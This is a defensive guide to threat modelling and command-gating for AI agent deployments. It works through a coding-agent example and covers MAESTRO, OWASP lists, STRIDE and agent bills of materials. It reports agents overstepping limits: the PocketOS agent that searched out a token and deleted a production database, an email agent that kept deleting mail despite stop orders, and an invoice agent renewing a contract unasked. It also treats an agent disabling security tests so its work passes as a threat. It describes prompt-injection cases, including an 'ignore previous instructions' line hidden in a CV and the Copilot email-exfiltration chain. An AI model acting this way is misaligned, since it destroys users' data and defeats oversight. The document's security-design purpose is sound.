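# Threat models and command-gating policies for AI agent deployments

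## What an agent deployment is, and what threat models and command gates do

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again until it has finished the task. An agent deployment is an agent together with the files it can open, the accounts it can use and the services it can call. Unlike a chatbot that only produces text, an agent can delete a database or publish a password by mistake. Whoever sets up the deployment therefore has to work out in advance what could go wrong and which actions the agent may take. A threat model is a written account of what the deployment can affect, what could go wrong and which control limits each harm. A command gate is a check outside the model that examines each proposed action before it runs and returns allow, ask or deny.

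An example adapted from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) shows how these parts work. A developer asks a coding agent running on their own machine to fix a parser bug in a private code repository. The agent may run the tests and propose the change for review in a draft pull request, but it may not merge the change into the main code or deploy it to the live system.

### One action through the loop

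Suppose the parser crashes on an empty file and the developer asks for a fix. The harness, the software around the model, places that request in a longer text called the prompt. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the prompt also contains standing instructions, definitions of the tools the model may call, a description of the working folder, and any guidance the user has saved (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The model receives all of this at once and returns either a message to the user or a tool call.

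A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, and a shell command is one kind. To read a file, the Codex model emits a short record with the name of the `shell` tool, the command `cat README.md` and the folder to run it in. The model can only produce text, so nothing has happened on the developer's machine yet. The harness picks up the record, runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which can now use the file's contents to choose the next step. The cycle stops when the model returns a message with no tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before that happens.

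Anthropic's documentation for its agent software includes an example much like the parser bug. A user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the test suite and gets three failures, reads the source and test files, edits the source, then runs the tests again and reports that all three pass. The model chooses each step after seeing the output of the previous one, so a deployer cannot review the sequence in advance, as they could with a script. The deployer has to judge actions as they come up or set limits that apply to all of them.

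A command gate makes that judgement between the tool call and its execution. Because agent actions pass through the harness at that point, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, describes the harness as a natural control point. The gate can pass the call on, hold it for a person to review, or refuse it. After a refusal in Anthropic's software, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The model may therefore attempt the same harmful action in a different way, so a rule that blocks only one way of doing it is not enough by itself.

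### Access and authorisation

The commands in the parser example run on the developer's machine and, by default, with the developer's access. If the login saved there can merge code, so can the agent. The service that hosts the repository checks that the login is genuine and that the account has the right to merge, but it cannot detect that the developer asked only for a draft. A valid credential, such as a password or an access token, shows that its holder can reach a system, but an ordinary credential carries no record of the task, which determines whether a given action was authorised.

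OpenAI's guide illustrates the gap with an agent that processes invoices. The agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the permitted range, so every technical check passes. But renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would probably recognise a new commitment and ask a manager. A conventional program would stop because the case falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal serves its goal and attempt the payment.

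Something similar happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to its founder, Jer Crane, whose account Notebookcheck relays, a coding agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and searched for an API token, a key that lets one program call another, to do it. The cloud provider's system required only a working token, and the deletion erased the company's production database and every backup. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that this took a single call to the provider and nine seconds.

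Broad credentials existed before agents, and for a long time the harm they did was tolerable. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the assumptions behind giving people wide privileges on desktop systems: most users act in good faith, audits and real-world consequences deter many of the rest, and people work slowly. An agent with the same privileges can use them at machine speed.

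Narrower credentials solve part of this problem. A token that can open pull requests but not merge them cannot be used to merge, whatever the model proposes. But no choice of token would solve the invoice case, because the agent needed the right to pay and only the purpose of this payment was wrong. Some of the authorisation therefore has to come from rules about the action and the task.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not an enforced limit

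The easiest remedy is for the developer to add a line to the prompt that forbids merging and deploying. The line is worth adding because it changes what the model tries to do, but the model can still merge and deploy, and it receives the line in the same stream of text as the rest of its input.

That matters because of prompt injection, in which the model follows text in material the agent reads as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. In the parser case, the sentence could be in a code comment or a bug report. OpenAI's guide gives a hypothetical example of repository text that tells the agent to install an unapproved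 dependency (outside code that the project would then rely on) and switch off a security test. *Focus on Agents*, part of Google's security framework for AI, describes mixing user commands with material from other sources as a primary security challenge for agents.

Databases had a weakness that looks the same, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Engineers solved it with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data apart so that the database never interprets the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent, because a model only uses its prompt to predict the next token, or fragment of text, from all the tokens so far. Developers label parts of the prompt with roles such as "system" and "user" and train models to give some roles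 priority. Li and colleagues call these roles "a learned convention rather than a hard security guarantee", because the software flattens the labelled parts into a single sequence and nothing in the model's architecture prevents it from following instructions in a low-priority part.

Training is still an important defense. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the known attempts to make ChatGPT leak a conversation fail because the model refuses. It predicts that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a person, but still recommends limits outside the model, using customer service as an analogy. A company gives its support staff rules about refunds, but it also caps refunds in software because it expects some customers to mislead staff anyway. The cap limits the loss even if nobody detects the lie. David C concludes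 that systems where no cap would make the loss bearable may not be a good use for a language model.

An instruction can also fail without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until told to. In a post that Willison reproduces on his blog, Yue explains that the inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, the step in which a harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. The summary left out the instruction. The agent began clearing old mail and continued despite three orders to stop, which Yue sent between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m.

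Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that compaction can drop early instructions, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request. This keeps the rules from being lost but does not enforce them. According to Anthropic's page on permissions, text in the prompt or in that file influences what the model attempts, while the harness enforces the permission rules.

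### How the threat model, the policy and the sandbox depend on one another

A team has to decide what a limit is for before it can enforce it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen security and privacy practitioners, reduces this work to four questions: what the team is building, how it could fail or come to harm, how the team will respond, and whether that response was good enough. The questions apply to any software. For an agent, OpenAI's guide says the answers should connect the authorised task, the inputs that can influence the agent and the authority it can exercise. In the parser example, the repository's text is one such input, the developer's login is a source of authority, and an unreviewed change in the live system is one of the harms a completed threat model would list. The guide also distinguishes an attempted action from a completed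 impact. The agent may well try to switch off the security test, and the deployer aims to keep that attempt from succeeding.

The deployer uses the threat model to write a gating policy, the set of rules that the command gate applies. The policy denies merges and deployments so that unreviewed changes cannot reach the live system. It allows the agent to run tests because the agent cannot do its job without them. A new dependency might be necessary or might result from an injected instruction, so the policy can require a person's approval. If the gate is ordinary code, a hostile comment in the repository cannot override its rules. Li and colleagues call this deterministic enforcement, meaning that conventional, verifiable code blocks the prohibited action regardless of what the model produces.

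Each rule also needs an enforcement point, the place in the system where it takes effect. This may be the harness, a gateway that relays calls to outside services, the operating system, or the target service. To enforce the ban on merging, for example, the harness could refuse the merge command, and the code host could also refuse any merge that lacks a review.

A gate can stop a harmless action, which delays work (a false block), or let a harmful one through (a false allow). False allows are hard to eliminate because the gate evaluates a description of the action before it runs, and the description can leave out most of what matters. For example, an agent may edit the test code and then run the usual test command. The gate allows the command because its rules permit it, and the command then runs whatever the agent put in the tests.

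The remedy for this kind of error is a sandbox, in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files, processes and network that a program can reach. If the tests run in a sandbox with a copy of the repository and no network connection, bad code can damage the copy, but it cannot read the developer's saved logins or send anything out. The Frontier Model Forum says that a prompt injection attack that achieves little against a tightly sandboxed agent with narrow permissions could lead to stolen data if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

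A sandbox limits only what runs inside it. OpenAI's guide warns that a harness does not by itself provide a sandbox. A sandbox may also cover only some tools. When Bolin described Codex in January 2026, its sandbox applied to the built-in shell tool, but tools that a user connected through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools and data) ran outside it and had to supply their own protection.

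A sandbox also cannot replace the gate. Lecture slides from UT Austin divide the subject into two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?", and the parser example needs an answer to both. The agent must be able to reach the code host to open a draft pull request, and a request to merge uses the same connection. A sandbox that filters traffic by address lets both through. The gate or the host must inspect the request itself to distinguish them.

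Deployers need the threat model to decide what command gates and sandboxes should cover. If a harm isn't in the threat model, the gate will have a rule for it only by chance, and the sandbox may enclose the wrong things. At PocketOS, an agent working on a staging task could find a token with power over production data. If the deployer had listed that token, they would have had a reason to move it, or at least to require a person's approval before a volume could be deleted.

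## What the threat model must list

Having to fill in a "credentials" field will probably make a deployer look for stray tokens like the one at PocketOS, which they might not do if they started from a blank page. A template of fourteen fields is enough for an ordinary agent deployment. Nine describe the deployment: the task, what it could damage, who takes part, and everything the agent can read, run, contact or leave behind. The other five record what could go wrong, what would limit the harm, and who keeps the answers current. The description comes first because a useful threat entry connects an input to a tool and an asset, so the team needs to have listed all three.

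In its advice on threat modelling for AI, Microsoft tells teams to describe the system as it really operates rather than the simplified version in design documents. For a coding agent, that means filling in the threat model's fields from the harness's settings and the logins saved on the machine.

### The task, the assets and the identities

The threat model should list the authorised task as specific actions, such as reproducing the crash, editing the parser, running the tests and opening a draft pull request. "Assist the developer with coding" is too vague for anyone to decide whether a merge is part of the task. The threat model should also list exclusions, which are actions the agent must not take even if they would help it finish. Without them, an agent can treat a gap in its instructions as permission, as the invoice agent did.

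The team should also state which parts of the system it has not analysed. Agents Playbook's *Threat Model Template* warns that reviewers otherwise assume coverage that the team does not have. The threat model for Apache Magpie, an open-source framework that runs on top of agent harnesses, excludes the model provider's infrastructure and the inner workings of the harness's sandbox, which Magpie relies on but does not maintain. It also records that a mode for merging changes without a human is "deliberately not implemented".

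Assets are whatever the deployment could expose, corrupt or destroy. Each entry should give the asset's location and the kind of harm, because different harms need different controls. For example, private source code mostly needs protection from disclosure, while the main branch needs protection from unreviewed changes. An entry like "company data" is too vague because it gives neither a location nor a harm. Some of the most valuable assets on a developer's machine are unrelated to the parser, such as logins for other systems, other repositories and uncommitted work. Microsoft adds that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as correctness. One such asset in the parser project is the correctness of its security tests, which are useful only if nobody has weakened them.

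The identities field covers the people who request, review and approve the work, and the machine accounts that carry it out. OpenAI advises companies to give an agent an identity distinct from any employee's, so that they can observe and limit its actions separately. If the agent has its own account on a code host, the host may accept the developer who requested a change as its independent reviewer, so the entry should state that somebody else approves the change.

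This field should also include machines that react to the agent. For example, a build server typically runs a project's tests under its own account when a pull request opens, and the agent may have written some of the code it runs. Just "service account" is a useless entry because it omits what the account can do and who is responsible for it.

### What the agent can read, run and contact

For the inputs field, the team lists everything that can enter the prompt and grades each item by who can write to it, which matters much more here than who can read it. A private repository may contain a library that strangers wrote, and a bug report may quote a customer's email. An item with several authors gets the grade of its least trusted author, and test output gets the grade of whatever the test processed. "Repository contents: trusted" is a bad entry because it hides the comments and reports through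 which an injected instruction could arrive.

The threat model needs a separate line for each effect a tool can have. Listing only the code host's name is useless, because one connection may let the agent search issues, push a branch, merge it and change the repository's settings. OpenAI's guide similarly distinguishes between searching tickets, changing records, sending something outside and administering the service. A tool's name can also understate its effect. A tool that runs tests can run any code the agent can write, and a tool that fetches web pages sends requests that can carry data to outside addresses.

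Agents also increasingly use tools that change something outside the agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on unapproved agents on company computers, cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that time, these tools rose from 27% to 65% of use.

The entry for each credential states what the credential permits, which resource it applies to, how long it lasts, where it is and how to revoke it. An entry that said only "API key, stored securely" would be little help to anyone responding to an incident. The list has to include credentials the agent could find as well as those issued to it, since the PocketOS agent searched for the token it used. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that work for one task and one resource. It also warns that ending a task might not invalidate a token already issued to another service, so a plan for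 stopping the agent needs a separate step to revoke credentials.

The entry for each network destination should name the host, the purpose and the data sent there. The model provider is easy to overlook, but even a harness on the developer's own machine may send it the files the agent reads. "HTTPS only" is a useless entry because it requires encryption but allows any destination. If a service has many customers, the entry should also name the permitted account or repository, because the same host might accept the company's code into a stranger's account.

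The threat model must list files that outlast the session, including saved memory, standing instructions, permission settings and the project files that specify which MCP servers a harness starts. Text that an attacker gets into one of these files can influence later tasks. Recording that the model has no memory is not enough if the harness loads an instruction file every time it starts. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, many agent programs read MCP settings from inside a repository, and a local MCP server runs with the permissions of the user's account. Someone who can edit those settings may therefore be able to start a program directly on the developer's machine.

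### Boundaries, threats and controls

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of the system that the team trusts to different degrees. Once the lists are complete, the team can follow each input through the system and mark every crossing and any check on the data there. It should look especially for crossings with no check. According to Microsoft, many teams find that AI systems fail more often in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries. "Firewall between the company and the internet" is a poor entry for the parser agent, because a customer's bug report is already inside the firewall when the agent reads it.

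Each threat entry should be a sentence that links a cause to a harm. For example, text in a bug report leads the agent to install an unapproved package, and the package's code steals the developer's logins. "Prompt injection" is too vague because it names neither an action to block nor an asset to protect. The cause can be something other than an attacker, such as the credential mismatch at PocketOS. STRIDE, a checklist of six types of attack, and the lists from OWASP, a software security non-profit, can help a team find threats to include.

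Teams can easily miss threats that arise from a combination of tools, because the tool list gives each capability its own line. The parser agent can read private code and fetch documentation from the web. Either ability alone would do little harm, but with both, an injected instruction could lead the agent to put private code into a request to an outside address. OpenAI recommends testing such combinations deliberately. Its other example is a shell with unrestricted network access, which can bypass higher-level controls. To find these cases, the team can mark which tools read private data, which bring in text from outsiders, and which send or change something elsewhere, then consider what an agent could do with several of them.

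Every threat needs at least one independent control, meaning one that still works when the model is mistaken or manipulated. An instruction in the prompt does not qualify, and neither does a permission file that the agent can edit. To judge whether the control is enough, the team works out the maximum completed effect, OpenAI's term for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before it needs another independent decision. For example, an agent that can merge code without review can put a bad change into the main branch, but if the code host requires a review before merging, the agent can only produce a bad draft.

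A control may limit only part of a threat. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer records and drafts replies, and a person approves each one before it goes out. The approval limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the records and might disclose them through another permitted route.

Residual risk is what could still go wrong with the controls in place. Microsoft regards it as an expected property of systems whose behaviour varies, rather than a failure of engineering, so "none" is almost never the right entry. "Low" is not much better without a description of the specific events that could still happen, which someone needs in order to accept or reject the risk.

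That person's name goes in the owner field. "Security team" is a useless entry because no individual then has to answer for the risk.

The last field lists the events that trigger a new review. Someone must be able to notice them, so they should be events such as a new credential or an incident. "Review as needed" is useless because it doesn't specify an event. OpenAI gives the example of a connector that is read-only when the team approves it, then gains a write action in an update. It advises keeping the new action blocked until the owner has reviewed it.

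### The completed threat model for the parser agent

The task, its limits and the threats to dependencies and security tests come from OpenAI's example. The names, time limits and other details are illustrative. One table describes the deployment and lists the review triggers. The other has a row for each threat.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authorised task | Reproduce the crash on an empty file, edit the parser and its tests, run the test suite, open one draft pull request |
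| Exclusions | Merging, deploying, changing security tests or build settings, adding a package without approval, working in other repositories. Not analysed: the model provider's own systems, flaws in the sandbox software |
| Assets | Private source code (disclosure); main branch and security tests (unreviewed change); logins in the developer's home folder (theft); uncommitted work (loss) |
| Identities | J. Hart, developer, requests the fix. A. Okafor, maintainer, approves merges. `parser-agent` is the agent's account on the code host. `build-runner` is the build server's account and holds deployment credentials |
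| Inputs, by who can write to them | Named staff: the developer's request, company-managed harness settings. Colleagues, after review: the project's own code. Anyone: customer text in bug reports, outside packages, public documentation, test output that repeats any of these |
| Tools, by effect | Read files in a separate working copy. Change files there (reversible). Run tests (runs any code the agent writes). Fetch documentation (sends a request to an address the agent chooses). Push to the agent's own branch and open a draft (visible to colleagues, starts the build server). No MCP servers |
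| Credentials | Issued: a code-host token for this repository, without access to the main branch, valid for eight hours, revocable by the maintainer; a key for the model provider. The harness keeps both outside the sandbox. Also on the machine: the developer's own code-host login and cloud keys |
| Network destinations | Model provider (prompts, including source code); code host (this repository only); internal package mirror; internal copy of the documentation |
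| Persistent files | Project instruction file, harness permission settings, project MCP settings. Saved memory is off |
| Trust boundaries | Bug report to prompt: no reliable check. Harness to shell: command gate, then sandbox. Working copy to code host: token scope and branch rules. Draft to build server: maintainer's approval before any credentials are available. Draft to main branch: maintainer's review |
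| Review triggers | A new tool, MCP server, credential or network destination; a change to the branch rules; a harness update that affects the sandbox; any incident |

| Threat | Independent control | Residual risk | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a comment or bug report leads the agent to install an unapproved package, which runs hostile code | The sandbox can reach only the internal mirror, which holds approved packages | An approved package turns out to be hostile and runs inside the sandbox | M. Lind, platform engineer |
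| The agent switches off a security test so that its change passes | The build server runs the security tests from the main branch, not from the agent's copy | The change contains a flaw that no test covers | A. Okafor |
| The agent merges or deploys its change | The code host refuses merges without the maintainer's review; the agent has no deployment credential | The maintainer approves a harmful change | A. Okafor |
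| The agent, or test code it wrote, reads the developer's saved logins | The sandbox has no access to the home folder | A flaw in the sandbox exposes them | M. Lind |
| **Combination:** the agent reads private code and fetches a web page, sending code to an outside address | A network filter refuses every destination not in the list | Code still reaches the model provider | M. Lind |
| **Combination:** the agent edits build settings and opens a draft, and the build server runs the edited settings with its own credentials | The build server withholds credentials from the agent's branches until the maintainer approves | Hostile code wastes build time | A. Okafor |
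| The agent deletes uncommitted work by mistake | The agent works in a separate copy | The agent loses its own changes | J. Hart |
| Injected text adds an instruction or an MCP server that affects later sessions | The sandbox makes the persistent files read-only | A colleague adds a harmful entry and a reviewer misses it | A. Okafor |

Most of these controls are at the code host, in the sandbox or on the network, so they would still work if the command gate misread a command. With all of them in place, the worst the agent can do to the code on its own is produce a harmful draft. But the harness sends source code to the model provider during normal work, without anyone making a further decision. M. Lind has to accept this disclosure before the agent starts.

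### What MAESTRO adds and what it costs

MAESTRO is a longer method for the same job. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the framework in February 2025. A separate open project has since combined it with OWASP's guide to multi-agent systems in a playbook with ten phases and a form for each main output.

The phases run in much the same order as the fourteen fields. In MAESTRO, the team starts with the business context and the architecture, then studies the likely attackers, the trust boundaries and the movement of assets. From these it identifies threats and plans mitigations, checks the source code to see whether the mitigations exist, assesses the remaining risk and writes up the result. The architecture phase has a layer mapping form, on which the team assigns every component to one or more of seven layers. For the parser agent, it might read:

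| Layer | Components |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The provider's model, reached over the network |
| 2. Data operations | The repository, bug reports, the documentation copy |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The harness, its tool definitions, the project instruction file |
| 4. Deployment infrastructure | The developer's machine, the sandbox, the build server |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The harness log, the code host's activity log |
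| 6. Security and compliance | The command gate, branch rules, the token issuer |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The developer, the maintainer, the code host, the package mirror |

The shorter template has no field for logs, which Layer 5 covers, so a team could complete all fourteen fields and still have no way to reconstruct what the agent did. MAESTRO also calls for at least one control that prevents and one that detects each threat of high or critical severity.

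The other forms are also more detailed. The trust boundary form in MAESTRO's *Templates* has twelve fields, including authentication method, authorisation check, input validation, encryption and logging. The team then rates the boundary as strong, moderate or weak, and would rate the crossing from bug report to prompt as weak. Even a strong rating does not show whether a request fits the task, which was the problem with the invoice agent's payment.

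The asset flow form follows one asset from creation to destruction, and the playbook says to complete one for every agent credential. The form can reveal copies that a simple list would miss. MAESTRO's *Worked Example* is a threat model for a hypothetical system of three agents that review and deploy code. It finds cloud credentials in the secrets manager, where the team would expect them, and also in the agents' working memory, where a crash report could expose them.

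The residual risk form records a mitigation's expected effectiveness separately from its implementation status. If the team cannot inspect the code, it has to treat a mitigation as only planned unless the vendor or an outside auditor supplies evidence that it exists. The team then mitigates, accepts, transfers or defers each remaining risk. An accepted or deferred risk needs a named owner, and critical ones need a monthly review.

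MAESTRO's *Quick Reference* estimates two to five days for a full analysis, one to two days for a standard one, and two to four hours for a lightweight one. Its decision tree for choosing among them requires the full analysis for any system that handles confidential data. The worked example classifies source code as confidential, so a team that does the same would spend days analyzing one agent that fixes bugs.

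A team with a single agent can save some of that time. MAESTRO's guidance for single-agent systems keeps all seven layers but drops threats that need several agents, such as collusion. It cuts the work on attackers from one or two hours to 15 to 30 minutes. MAESTRO's *Quickstart* has a 30-minute version that produces 10 to 15 threats and is presented as a starting point.

Another drawback is the amount of follow-up work. The worked example has eight threats and 32 mitigations, of which five are in place, seven are partly in place and 20 do not exist. Automatic replacement of leaked secrets appears twice, once as not implemented and once as part of a partly implemented control. A busy team's register will probably contain similar inconsistencies, since even a teaching example does.

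Automation speeds up the analysis but may create more tasks. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) describe their own scanning tool, which examined the code of a representative agent in about three seconds. It found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats, and produced 204 mitigation recommendations. The tool mostly covers layers 1 to 3, so a team would still have to examine infrastructure, logs and outside services by other means.

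A small team with one coding agent is better off starting with the fourteen fields. It can then add MAESTRO's asset flow form for each credential and its boundary form for each route to the main branch, since mistakes there would do the most harm. It may not be worth building much around the layer numbers, because the Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open review in June 2026, has ten layers instead of seven.

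### Agent bills of materials

One change to a settings file can make a threat model out of date. An agent bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of an agent's components, which a program can regenerate and compare with the previous version. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* includes models, tools, MCP servers, knowledge sources, memory and ordinary software packages in the inventory. It calls for an update whenever a component is added or removed, or its capabilities change.

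Companies keep software bills of materials, which list the packages in a program but contain little information about what an agent may do. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) give the example of an agent that imports a browser library. The package list shows the library but not whether the agent can send an external email without approval. Their format adds fields for tool permissions, credential scope, memory, approval rules and logs.

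A reviewer also needs to see an MCP server's tool descriptions and parameters, as well as the package's name and version. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that these descriptions and parameters affect the agent's plans. A basic entry can still be short. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes one that gives a file-management server's name and its permissions to read one folder and write to another.

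An inventory used for threat modelling must show how components connect, because one agent that can both send email and read customer records poses a different risk from two agents that can each do one of these. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested four inventory generators on 100 agent programs. None of the three existing generators recorded which agent could use which tool, even though one of them produced 3,615 entries, the most of the four. The fourth, the researchers' own analyser, traces these links in the source code and found 403. It works on Python programs built with five common frameworks and does not cover off-the-shelf coding agents such as Claude Code.

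For such an agent, the team can write the inventory by hand or generate it from the harness's settings, then have a program flag the differences after each change. Dutta and Moharir tested this kind of comparison on inventories of 13 open-source agents. They introduced 33 changes, such as a new tool or the removal of an approval rule, and their program detected and correctly classified all of them. Because they edited the inventories directly, the test shows only that the comparison works when the inventory is accurate. The program would miss a new tool that nobody had added to the inventory.

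Even an automatic search can look in too few places. The detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* finds MCP servers by reading settings files in the user's profile, but its catalogue does not cover servers declared in a project's own repository. A search for the parser agent would have to read both locations and list the tokens on the code host. A record of each run can also help. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes one that distinguishes the skills (packaged instructions and code that an agent can load) on a machine from those the agent activated in that run.

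The formats are still unsettled. OWASP plans to extend three existing software inventory standards, but only the CycloneDX version had reached a working draft, and the other two were waiting for contributors. A small team can use a plain text file, kept beside the threat model in the repository and regenerated whenever the agent's settings change. If the new file contains an extra tool, the maintainer knows to update the tools field. The maintainer still has to decide whether the tool belongs in the task and work out who can write the text it brings in, because the settings don't include this information.

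## Finding the threats and ranking them

The threat table for the parser agent has eight rows, but the inventory doesn't guarantee that these are enough, because it shows which tools and credentials the agent can access, not how the agent could do harm. Checklists of known threats help a team notice what it has overlooked. Some harms arise only from a sequence of steps, and the team can find those only by tracing data through the system from an untrusted source to something that needs protection.

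### STRIDE at one trust boundary

Microsoft engineers devised STRIDE for ordinary software in the late 1990s. The name is an acronym of six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (changing data without permission), repudiation (acting in a way that nobody can later prove), information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unusable) and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). A team takes a trust boundary and works out how each of the six could happen there. For the parser agent, the boundary between the working copy and the code host might give these results:

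| Category | Threat | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone steals the agent's token and pushes code as `parser-agent` | The token expires after eight hours, and the harness keeps it outside the sandbox |
| Tampering | The agent's branch changes after the maintainer has approved it | The code host cancels an approval when new code arrives |
| Repudiation | Nobody can tell whether J. Hart or the agent wrote a harmful line | The agent has its own account, and the host logs every push |
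| Information disclosure | The agent copies a customer's details from a bug report into the draft | A filter removes personal details before the agent reads the report |
| Denial of service | The agent pushes hundreds of times, and each push starts the build server | The build server limits the number of runs per hour |
| Elevation of privilege | The agent changes the repository's settings so that it can merge | The token gives no access to settings |

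The tampering row exposes a gap in the earlier threat model. Several threats there depend on the maintainer's review, but no row covers code that changes after it.

STRIDE works less well at the boundary where a bug report enters the prompt. A customer who types an instruction into a bug report has not impersonated anyone or broken into anything, and the form is there for customers to type in. A reviewer who already knows about prompt injection could classify it as tampering or elevation of privilege, but would not think of it from STRIDE's six categories alone.

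### What the lists for AI systems add

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats and mitigations, describes 17 threats that agents introduce or make worse. It provides six questions for identifying the relevant ones: does the agent choose its own steps, rely on stored memory, act through tools, depend on authentication, need people to take part, or work with other agents? The parser agent works alone, so the team can rule out three threats, leaving 14 to consider. The project instruction file counts as stored memory, so the team should answer yes to the memory question.

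Many of these threats don't require an agent to exceed its permissions. In one of OWASP's examples of tool misuse, an attacker gets an agent that is allowed to make bookings to reserve 500 seats instead of one. In an example of memory poisoning, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule until an AI travel agent records chartered flights as free. OWASP also includes attacks on the people who supervise agents, such as sending a reviewer so many requests that they start approving without reading. The parser team had recorded "the maintainer approves a harmful change" as a residual risk, and flooding the reviewer is a specific cause the team can plan for.

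In December 2025 OWASP (2025) also released a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. The ten risks are:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse and exploitation
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure inter-agent communication
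8. Cascading failures
9. Human-agent trust exploitation
10. Rogue agents

John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, illustrates the third risk with a developer's assistant that holds a powerful token for the code host (Sotiropoulos 2026, in *Agentic Security*). The assistant leaks the token to a less privileged agent when it hands over a task. An attacker who can send requests to the second agent then gets it to make a private repository public. The parser team can use this example to check its earlier decision to keep the token in the harness and out of the prompt.

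The Top 10 also gives teams a shared name for each threat they find, which they can use to look up remedies. In May 2026 OWASP published a table that links the ten risks to AIUC-1, a standard that outside auditors use to certify agents. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, highlights the table's caveat that a link "identifies relevance, not sufficiency", which means a team could meet every requirement linked to a risk and still be exposed to it.

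MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used, or researchers have demonstrated, against AI systems. MITRE, an American research non-profit, arranged it by the attacker's goal at each stage, as in ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional attacks. A team that has found a possible attack can use ATLAS to see how others have carried out each step, then decide what to test and which events to log. ATLAS is much less useful for accidents, because its entries describe what attackers do.

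### What a ranked list can show about one deployment

OWASP has a separate Top 10 for all applications built on language models, not just agents. The 2026 edition is the first for which OWASP tested the experts' ranking against thousands of recorded incidents. Excessive agency, giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk where the experts' ranking most clearly matches the incident record. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that supply chain risks are now fourth and the poisoning of data and models is fifth.

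The final order depends heavily on expert judgement. Prompt injection is still first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be right, but the count would also be low if injection rarely worked or if victims rarely recognised it, and the incident record is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Misinformation is only seventh, although it is one of the most frequent causes of recorded incidents.

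A team can reasonably use the list to decide what to look for and to persuade a manager that an agent's permissions deserve a review. The team can't use it to estimate how likely an incident is in its own deployment. The incident record leaves out deployments where nothing went wrong, so it can't be used to calculate an incident rate, and the ranking doesn't reflect the team's own controls. For example, an agent that cannot merge or deploy has less excessive agency than one that can, wherever that risk ranks this year.

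Working down the list in order would also be a mistake, because a team would start by trying to detect injected text and reach the agent's permissions third, even though the permissions determine how much damage an injection can do. OWASP's own advice on prompt injection is to assume that the model will eventually follow a hostile instruction and to limit what it can then do.

### Chains of permitted steps

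Schneider, a security architect, argues that a team can apply STRIDE to every component of an agent and still miss the attack. Schneider's example is an office assistant that reads email. Its four components all pass because the mailbox requires a login, the retrieval system filters the documents it fetches, only authorised users can reach the model, and each tool checks permissions.

Schneider's *Every Component Passed Review* recounts how researchers at Aim Labs showed in June 2025 that a single email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot disclose private messages. The recipient did not have to open the email. When they later asked for a summary of recent mail, Copilot read the hidden text, and its reply made the user's browser send private content to an outside address. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw on its servers. Limiting the addresses that a reply can contact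 would have helped, but a more careful review of the mailbox or the retrieval system probably would not have, because each component had done what its designers intended.

This is an objection to reviewing components in isolation, but Schneider still recommends STRIDE for individual components. OpenAI also suggests modelling the parts separately at first, because that is easier than modelling the whole system. The team then has to trace paths from low-trust input to a consequential effect and find the independent boundary that limits each path.

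For the parser agent, one path starts with a customer's bug report, which the agent reads because it describes the crash. Text in the report leads the agent to add harmful code to the project and open a draft pull request. The agent is allowed to edit files and open drafts. The build server then runs the project's tests, as it does for every draft, under an account that holds deployment credentials. If those credentials are available during the tests, the harmful code can use them to reach the live system, even though no step broke a rule.

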